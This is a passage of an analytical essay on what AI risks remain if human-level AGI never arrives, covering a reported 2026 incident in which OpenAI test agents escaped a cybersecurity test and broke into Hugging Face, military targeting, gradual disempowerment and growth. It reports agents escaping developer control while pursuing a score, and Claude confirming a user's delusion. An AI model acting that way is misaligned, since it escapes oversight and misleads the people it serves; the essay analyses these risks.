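Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that the attack resulted from neglected engineering, and that talk of machines with intentions lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. She is probably right that ordinary precautions would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for the test, and later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make such break-ins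 more than 100 times rarer. But this is only partly reassuring, because companies in every industry sometimes neglect ordinary precautions, and an agent can do damage whether or not it has intentions.

The incident is not evidence that the agents wanted power for its own sake or would have fought to survive. OpenAI could still shut down the test runs. The outside evidence is also limited. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Greenblatt and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI, but their agreement with the company did not cover how well its safeguards worked or how far the breach went.

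Transformer's article claims that loss of control requires AGI, which may be true of a permanent loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and in February they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. But the July agents, which were well short of human-level AGI, escaped their developer's control for days. The harm such agents could do depends largely on what they can reach. These agents reached data and servers, but if agents pursuing a good score just as persistently could reach the controls of a chemical plant, people might die. The most extreme case, in which an AI agent starts a biological weapons project by itself, remains hypothetical. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out that there is no public evidence of this ever happening.

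### Military and nuclear decisions

Existing military AI systems can suggest targets by quickly sorting through images and intelligence reports, but their speed makes mistakes harder to catch. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

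Accounts of the cause differ. Newsweek describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, but said that a human makes the final decision. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI contributed. AI could have contributed even if a human made the final decision, because a person with little time to check a suggestion may simply approve it.

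A targeting mistake with ordinary bombs can kill hundreds of people, but one that started a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that extinction through a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely, but they accept that AI could accidentally kill millions, for example if a government built it into an autonomous nuclear strike system. They think a flawed, fairly unintelligent system is more likely to cause such an accident than a superintelligent one. If they are right, never reaching AGI would not remove this danger, and might prolong the period in which armed forces rely on flawed systems.

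AI could also make nuclear war more likely without controlling any weapons. Browne's *AI could lead to a nuclear war by 2040, US think-tank warns* reports on a 2018 RAND paper, which warned that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040. Deterrence works because a country that suffers a nuclear attack can still strike back. If one country's AI seemed able to find all of a rival's hidden missiles from satellite images, the rival might fire first in a crisis for fear of losing them. This could happen even if the AI did not work, as long as the rival believed that it did. Andrew Lohn, a co-author of the RAND paper, added in Fox News' *Doomsday AI machines could lead to nuclear war, think tank paper warns* that governments may feel pressure to use AI before it is mature.

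### From catastrophe to existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Very few disasters would do that. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, far more than any war has, but it would leave about as many people alive as there were in 2015.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that every step towards extinction requires its own evidence. One has to show that AI could start a disaster, and also explain why the harm would spread worldwide, why attempts to stop it would fail, and why no scattered group of survivors could recover. Evidence that AI could start a disaster, such as a high score on a virology test, does little to show that survivors could not recover.

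Michael Vermeer of RAND considered several ways AI could cause human extinction and concluded that it is possible but extremely difficult, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. He thought nuclear war was an unlikely route and pandemics were a bigger threat. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that killing everyone would be easy once humans had lost control, because the AI would then have billions of years to do it. This reply is reasonable if AI could run the world without us, but much weaker for systems that never reach human-level AGI. As Richards and colleagues observe, AI depends on people to mine its metals, build its chips and repair its power stations. Replacing those people would be especially hard for a system with lasting gaps in its abilities.

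Forecasters disagree much more about extinction than about catastrophe, defined here as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives median estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament of the risk from engineered pathogens through 2100.

| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophes per extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
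| Experts on biological risk | 3% | 1% | 3 |

The experts put the probability of a catastrophe about four times as high as the superforecasters did, and the probability of extinction 100 times as high. They therefore disagreed mostly about whether humanity would survive the worst pandemics, which is mainly a question about biology and society rather than AI. The deaths of hundreds of millions of people would be reason enough to prevent such a pandemic, whichever group is right.

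### Making other dangers worse

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that even if sub-AGI systems are unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe directly, they could make one more likely by worsening other dangers. An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes us less able to respond, though it may not be such a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could push governments to build and use more dangerous weapons.

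In one of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's examples, governments believe that a rival country is winning a race to develop AI. This belief could make them spend less on safety, cooperate less on other problems and invest in autonomous weapons. These changes would increase the chance of war, and war would increase the chance that someone used nuclear or biological weapons. No AI system in this chain has to be generally intelligent, and governments only have to believe they are in a race for it to start. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also discuss slower effects, such as weaker institutions and more concentrated power.

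The indirect effect could easily be larger than the direct one. Suppose that all other dangers together have a 4% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and that AI raises this chance by a quarter, to 5%. If the chance of a sub-AGI system causing such a catastrophe directly were 0.1%, the indirect effect of one percentage point would be ten times as large.

These numbers are invented. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show that AI could plausibly make other dangers worse, but they don't estimate by how much, and they deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. If AI instead made the other dangers a quarter less likely to end in existential catastrophe, it would subtract one percentage point, so the argument depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

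### Attack and defence

In computer security, the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, because whoever finds a flaw can either exploit it or fix it. It helps defenders that a software company can fix a flaw once for all its customers, although each customer still has to install the update. Attackers can take more risks, since a criminal whose tool fails can try again. Bengio and colleagues note that hospitals and power companies need reliable tools, but that there are no standard quality tests for AI security tools.

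Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defence. During the July attack, Hugging Face could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones instead, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Frustration over this led Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations to form an alliance to share defensive tools.

Biological defence is slower, because vaccines take time to make and distribute. But several defences work no matter how the attacker learned to make the pathogen. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check what their customers order, and the United States tightened its rules on this in 2026. Bengio and colleagues add that cleaner indoor air and medicines that work against many viruses would probably reduce the risk at least somewhat. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200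 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case. Better defences can make war more likely, since a country that thinks it can shoot down its rival's missiles has less to fear from starting one. AI could still help by detecting false alarms, but the most important protections are political, such as agreements to keep AI out of launch decisions.

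Without an intelligence explosion, defenders would have more time to use the best models to find flaws before attackers had anything as good. This head start may be short, however, because OpenAI expects many other models, including freely available ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

If AI eventually stopped improving, computer security might get much better. Defenders could use the best AI to check each program before releasing it, and attackers with the same AI would find few flaws that the defenders had missed. But nobody can release a corrected version of the human immune system, so the risk of an engineered pandemic could last until people had built the physical defences to stop one.

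## Slow loss of human control that needs neither

AI could gradually take over work, decisions and policing until most people had little say in how their societies ran, even if it never reached human-level AGI or improved explosively. If people's loss of control over their future were drastic and permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Sub-AGI systems could plausibly take away much of people's influence, particularly by helping a small group hold power, but it is less clear that they could make the loss permanent.

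### Small harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the resources that people need to live. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, roughly as follows:

1. Many AI systems cause separate, local problems, such as fraud, unemployment or false news.
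2. The problems spread, because banks, power grids, governments and armies depend on one another.
3. They make one another worse. Unemployment can increase distrust of the government, for example, which then struggles to pass a plan to help the unemployed.
4. Society becomes less able to repair itself, until a shock that it would once have survived causes a collapse.

Suppose a country has five safeguards in a crisis, including its power grid, its banks and trusted news. If each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, all five fail in one crisis out of 100,000. If AI raises each chance to 50%, all five fail in one crisis out of 32. No single change looks existential, but together they make total failure about 3,000 times as likely. Real safeguards tend to fail together, so the true increase would probably be smaller.

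Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its problems:

- **Manipulation.** AI assistants produce so much personalised propaganda and fake evidence that rational public debate becomes nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
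- **Surveillance and loss of trust.** Democracies adopt the monitoring methods of authoritarian states, and people start to censor themselves.
- **Economic trouble.** AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and trade has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
- **Rights violations.** AI systems single out people for unfair treatment, and nobody has to explain why.

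Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. Governments are busy with their own emergencies and citizens no longer believe what they hear, so there is no coordinated response. AI errors disrupt hospitals and communications, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

This scenario does not require human-level AGI, and it is a plausible route to a global catastrophe. Its weak point is the claim that recovery might be impossible. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. Those connections explain how a collapse would spread, but the claim that it would be permanent needs a separate argument. COVID-19 reached almost every country within months, yet most economies were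 growing again within two years.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of human control without a collapse. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. People visibly influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy. The need for human work may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

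In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses produce what ordinary people want because ordinary people earn wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, more income would go to the AI's owners, and businesses would have less reason to produce what everyone else wanted.

Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even some harsh governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and can therefore pay less attention to its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That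 is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are mostly fairly well off but have little power to change their government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. This suggests that losing the need for taxpayers is much less dangerous where strong institutions already exist.

Culture also depends on people, because ideas have always needed human minds to spread. An ideology that destroyed its followers would eventually disappear with them. AI could weaken this limit by creating and spreading ideas itself. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotional and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it online, those posts became training data for later models, and some can now adopt the same personality after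 a few lines of prompting.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because a government no longer has a reason to protect them.

Using government to correct an unhealthy economy can move the problem into government itself. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. That prevents poverty, but it leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

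### How much work AI would have to take over

Kulveit and colleagues mostly have in mind AI that can replace people at almost everything, but several steps in their argument require much less.

| Step in the argument | How much human work AI must replace |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them | None, since this describes the world today |
| AI makes institutions better at things that already harm people, such as selling addictive products | Very little |
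| People lose influence as institutions come to depend on them less | Some |
| Trouble in the economy, the state or culture spreads to the other two | Some |
| Most people lose their bargaining power | Most people's work, but not every kind of work |
| Humanity as a whole can no longer influence what happens | Nearly all |

If AI never reaches human level, the last step may never happen. In the simple model Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them. A lasting gap in AI's abilities could prevent that collapse, because work that only people can do would become more valuable as everything else became cheap.

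Whether this protects most people depends on who can do the remaining work. Suppose AI does everything except the jobs of 5% of workers. If those jobs are caring for the elderly, millions of people could learn to do them, so many would still have some bargaining power, although competition might keep wages low. If the jobs require a rare talent for directing research, society would depend on a few thousand specialists, who could demand very high pay, and most people would have no such leverage.

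People without economic power can still have political power. Retired people do little paid work, but democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Moral pressure also matters. Britain gave up a profitable slave trade in 1807, partly because of revolts by enslaved people and partly because of a large public campaign by people who had nothing to gain. So we think growing inequality in a working democracy would be a serious problem but probably not an existential one. The danger is much greater if AI lets a small group ignore votes and protests.

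### Surveillance and its limits

Governments already use AI to control people. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian research institute ASPI, describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses language models and other AI systems to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study that found 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance.

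Spending money on surveillance does not guarantee that it works. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that a government trying to predict who will cause trouble faces a "calibration dilemma". It punishes innocent people and causes anger if its system flags people too readily, but misses real opponents if the system is too cautious. The problem is severe because active opponents are rare. Suppose a system screens a million people, 100 of whom are real threats, and correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else. It flags 99 threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred is a threat.

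Anastasopoulos and Lian believe that better AI cannot remove this problem, but that seems too strong. Checking 10,000 people used to require a large staff, but a language model could read all their messages cheaply. If this second check were also 99% accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 98 real threats and 100 innocent people would remain on the list. In practice, the two checks would often make the same mistakes, because people who use coded language or leave their phones at home may escape both. Local officials also distort the data to please their superiors.

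A government that already knows whom it wants to stop has a much easier task. In 2022, depositors in China's Henan province wanted to protest after losing access to their savings. Officials reportedly turned the depositors' COVID-19 health codes red, which prevented them from travelling. This required a list of names and a system everyone had to use, but no intelligent prediction. Even so, the government's control was far from complete. Protests against the COVID-19 restrictions broke out across the country that November, and the government dropped many of them within weeks.

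More recent evidence comes from Iran, where the government still needed armed men after installing AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. Many women kept breaking it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

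### Force without soldiers

A ruler who relies on soldiers has to worry that they will refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. Kulveit and colleagues point out that security forces limit a government because they can disobey particular orders or let someone overthrow it. AI could weaken both limits without being able to do everything a soldier does.

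Suppose a ruler needs 100,000 soldiers to control a capital city during protests. Many of the soldiers will have friends and relatives among the protesters. With armed drones, the ruler might need only 2,000 operators and technicians, who could be chosen for their loyalty and paid extremely well. But each of them would matter more than a soldier with one rifle, because a single technician who switched sides might disable hundreds of drones.

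Needing fewer people would also help anyone who wanted to seize power. If each member of a conspiracy has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot with 500 members has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, but a plot with 20 members has an 82% chance. The conspirators might not need their own weapons either, because if a whole army used one AI system, someone who secretly changed its instructions could take control of many units at once.

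Some of this would work with narrow systems, but a government that needed almost nobody would require AI close to human level.

| What the ruler wants | Narrow systems could | Only AI close to human level could |
|---|---|---|
| To watch people | Recognise known faces and filter messages | Investigate unfamiliar plots with little human help |
| To use force | Follow and attack chosen targets | Plan a campaign and keep an army supplied and repaired |
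| To govern | Process taxes, permits and benefits | Replace the officials who deal with unexpected problems |
| To stay in power | Help to detect rivals | Carry out the ruler's aims after the ruler's death |

### When people supply the plan

Arguments that AI might seize power usually assume a system that is highly capable, makes its own plans and understands how power works. But people can supply the planning and the understanding of power. The people behind Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, chose the target, gathered the intelligence and prepared the attack over several years. An intelligence agency could likewise decide whom to attack and when to hide, and use an AI system that was superb at hacking but could not plan.

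A narrow system might also excel at persuasion. Developers can collect reactions from millions of people, and human psychology changes slowly, so the data stay useful for a long time. A political party might use such a system on the whole electorate, or a lobbying group might aim a stronger version at a few politicians. Neither system would need to understand its users' goals.

This is arguably ordinary human wrongdoing with a better tool. That makes some of it easier to prevent, because the police and the courts have long experience with conspirators, who have to communicate and can direct only so many operations at once. The courts can't help, though, if the conspirators already control them. AI software also differs from most weapons, which do one kind of damage, because the same software might help with hacking, propaganda and fraud, and copying it costs very little.

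### Would there be time to correct it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues against both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues that slow harms give people time to notice and respond. Jedlička complains that the feedback in their scenarios only ever makes things worse. In these scenarios, people lose their jobs, privacy and influence, but never organise effectively to get them back.

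Workers' past resistance to machines makes such passivity unlikely. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. American screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI, among other issues. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths, since the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's government controls it tightly. People would lose influence worldwide only if all of these paths led to that loss.

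He adds that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". This could happen even if AI never reached human level. If enough people believed that machines were about to make them powerless, the resulting conflict could change how societies use AI, for better or worse.

Jedlička is right that the scenarios underrate resistance, but resistance does not always succeed. Machines spread despite the Luddites smashing them. British workers eventually won the vote, legal unions and better conditions, but at a time when factories still needed their labour. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose that advantage. They also suggest that a government with advanced AI could stop unrest before it grew, though Iran's experience shows that current systems cannot reliably do this.

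### Why correction might fail

Competition could push people to give up control even if they would rather keep it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country may fear falling behind other countries. This pressure is strongest if AI works better without human involvement. If AI always had serious weaknesses, companies that kept people in charge might make fewer expensive mistakes, so competition could favour human control in some industries.

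Early choices can also become hard to reverse. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. Once thousands of trains and stations fit one gauge, changing it is very expensive. A government that runs its tax, benefit and court systems on one company's AI could find it similarly hard to switch, although people still make expensive changes when they want them badly enough.

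Lost skills may be a bigger obstacle. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations which replace workers with AI save money immediately but lose the knowledge they need to check and maintain their own systems. They also hire fewer beginners, so fewer people become experts. This is a particular danger with sub-AGI systems, which could be good enough to replace most staff but still need human experts. If software companies stopped hiring beginners for fifteen years and then resumed, it would take another ten years for the new engineers to gain ten years' experience. That delay could make a crisis much worse, although a society that still had books, retired experts and AI tutors could eventually rebuild the skills.

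People may also fail to correct the problem because they like what is happening. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. The most common severe problem was the risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion that conspirators were following them. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases.

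Milder problems were more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it. Yet users who rated their conversations gave the risky ones a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies that train AI to earn good ratings could therefore encourage dependence without intending to.

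Among conversations that users rated, the share with at least a moderate risk appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Their study also covers only individual conversations, and letting Claude write a message to a partner does not make anyone less able to vote or strike. The study is therefore evidence that people sometimes welcome dependence on AI, but not that they are losing political or economic power.

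Sienicki and Sienicki note that dependence on AI does not by itself amount to disempowerment. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and every realistic way of regaining it. Sub-AGI systems would struggle to cause this. Dictators die, and their supporters quarrel over who comes next. A human-level AGI might go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes for centuries, but a system that could not handle new situations would need people to keep adjusting it, and any of them might change its instructions. A dictatorship could still last a very long time if each generation of officials benefited from it and surveillance kept everyone else from organising. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948 with much cruder tools.

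## What to expect and plan for if AGI never comes

Even if human-level AGI never arrives, AI could change most jobs, though this might take decades. People would have to deal with pandemics, wars and a shrinking workforce without the help an AGI might have given. Some companies that are spending heavily on AI would lose money. Many of the precautions worth taking would be the same as if AGI were coming.

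### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed picture of a world without AGI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think people can stay in control of it and its effects will spread over decades, as those of earlier technologies did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean minor. They describe a period in which AI is far more advanced than it is today. They decline to predict what comes after that period, and they don't claim that AGI will never arrive.

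"AI as Normal Technology" divides progress into four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and finally organisations and laws change to make use of them. Each step has its own speed limits, so faster research alone may not change much. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first generating station, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

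Adoption is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. In his World Bank slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses radiology as a warning against predicting that whole professions will vanish. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades.

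AI could keep improving under this forecast. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly. A world without AGI could therefore have both machines that prove famous theorems and ordinary economic growth.

### The case for resilience

Slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator first. They propose resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

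Their main example is computer security. In the internet's early years, malicious programs spread around the world and 15-year-olds brought down major websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and getting better at repairing it, and governments did not restrict computers. For years, some automatic tools have been far better than unaided humans at finding flaws. Anyone can download them, but they have mostly helped defenders. For biological weapons, the equivalent measures include checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

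The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands, for example by licensing developers or banning the release of models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would be very hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best. They also consider nonproliferation brittle, because a society that relied on it would have few other defences if a cheaper way of training models got around the restrictions.

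This argument is stronger for computer security than for biology, where defences take longer to put in place and even a short delay in the spread of a dangerous ability could save many lives. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that brief restrictions can help if defenders use the time well. They also admit that resilience requires many government bodies to cooperate, which the United States has not been good at.

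### The main criticism

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the most eager users determine how quickly AI matters, not the most cautious ones. A hospital may take years to approve an AI tool while its doctors consult a chatbot on their phones. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Much of the other use was for tasks such as transcribing notes.

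The most important of these eager users are AI companies, which face little regulation when they use new systems in their own research. The AI Futures Project expects the resulting feedback loop to produce AI that can overcome most of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop partly because their software needed so much experience, while a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. If AI learned that efficiently, developing a reliable product might not take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, so improving a system's design cannot remove them.

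In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near self-improvement, a view that now looks less plausible. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, now says that people should take self-improvement seriously, and that the framework holds unless something like self-improvement causes a sudden break. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds that adoption is slow because of institutions rather than AI, and that even a slow transformation could be greater than any before it.

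If neither AGI nor an intelligence explosion ever happens, much of this criticism loses its force. The AI Futures Project accepts that ordinary control methods might work indefinitely on AI that stayed fairly unintelligent and did not pursue goals on its own. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were already pursuing a goal in ways nobody had intended, so ordinary control methods would have to improve even without AGI.

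### Where the two groups agree

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the *AI 2027* group published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They defined strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans, which is a stricter standard than human-level AGI. The *AI 2027* members added that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, which leaves open the possibility of an intelligence explosion without AGI.

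Some of their shared forecasts already look too cautious. They expected AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics by late 2026. None of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, and that forecast may hold up better.

Their policy recommendations depend much less on dates:

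- Developers don't yet know how to make AI reliably behave as intended, so everyone should treat each system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test their systems, and the law should protect whistleblowers.
- Governments need enough technical experts to follow what AI companies are doing.
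- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

People who disagree about almost everything after 2030 agree on this list, so it's a good starting point for anyone unsure whether AGI will arrive.

### Dangers that would remain

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. The largest part was AI that does not share human values, at 1 in 10. His other main estimates were:

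| Danger | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human origin | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural dangers together | 1 in 10,000 |

If these dangers are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 9%, so removing the danger from AI would roughly halve Ord's total. His figures are rough personal judgements from before ChatGPT, and sub-AGI systems may have raised the risk of an engineered pandemic since then.

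A controllable AGI might have reduced that 9% risk. Without one, the other dangers could last much longer. If the risk stayed at 9% every century, humanity would have about a 40% chance of getting through the next thousand years. People can lower the risk themselves, though, so it need not stay that high.

If AGI never comes, the loss might be greatest for pandemics, because millions of expert AI workers could have designed vaccines and planned their production far faster than people can. The loss might matter less for climate change, because people already have solar panels, nuclear reactors and electric cars, and much of the difficulty is in building enough of them and persuading governments to pay. Wars often start because governments don't trust each other, and better technology might not change that. AGI could also have made war more likely if one country had feared that another would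 get it first.

### Growth with fewer people

Without AGI, new ideas would still depend on human researchers, whose numbers may eventually fall. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak in the 2080s. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones worked out that if ideas keep getting harder to find while the number of researchers keeps shrinking, technology and living standards level off as the population dwindles.

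Suppose technology now improves at *g* per year and the number of researchers shrinks at *n* per year. With λ again measuring how much extra researchers help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find, technology can never become better than today's by more than a factor of

(1 + βg / λn)^(1/β)

If *g* and *n* are both 1%, λ is 1 and β is 3, which is close to one estimate for the American economy, this comes to the cube root of 4, or about 1.6, so technology would never become twice as good as it is today. If the number of researchers stayed constant, progress would slow but never reach a limit.

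Partial automation would raise the limit. If AI could do 90% of research tasks, as in the earlier example, research could become 10 times as productive, or up to 366 times if abundant AI work partly made up for scarce human work. A tenfold gain would raise the factor from 1.6 to about 3.1, and a 366-fold gain would raise it to about 10. Either gain would only postpone the levelling off. At a decline of 1% a year, a tenfold boost to research would be gone after about 230 years.

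To remove the limit, AI would have to keep taking over more of the work. If it made each remaining researcher 1% more productive every year, that would offset the decline in the number of researchers. At 4% a year, total research effort would grow by about 3% a year, and technology could keep improving at about 1% a year indefinitely. Growth can therefore continue without human-level AGI, though it may depend on sub-AGI systems that keep getting more useful to researchers.

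### Investments that assume AGI

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated items. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that leading AI companies are using more capital, relative to the size of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

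Data centres can also earn money from sub-AGI systems, so only part of this money is a bet on AGI. Suppose a $100 billion data centre would earn $300 billion over its lifetime if AGI arrived and $80 billion if it didn't. An investor who gave AGI a 30% chance would expect to earn $146 billion, so it would make sense to build, even though the investor would lose $20 billion if AGI never came. Below about a 9% chance of AGI, the expected earnings would no longer cover the $100 billion. Falling confidence in AGI could therefore stop such projects long before anyone had shown that AGI was impossible.

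Slow adoption could cause losses too. Telephone companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s and several went bankrupt, but people used the cables for decades afterwards. AI chips become outdated within several years. If businesses take twenty years to reorganise around AI, today's chips will be scrap before most of the demand arrives, although the buildings and power lines may still be useful.

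The losses could spread to banks and pension funds that had lent the money. People can make the same mistake in their own lives, for instance by giving up medical training or not saving for retirement because they expect AGI to make both pointless.

### Adding up the risk

Someone who is unsure about both AGI and an explosion can still estimate the total risk by multiplying the probability of each future by the chance of a catastrophe in that future, then adding the results. The table uses the four probabilities from the earlier example, in which an explosion has a 10% chance if AGI never arrives, but the chances of catastrophe are invented. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. For simplicity, AGI and an explosion each either happen by then or never happen.

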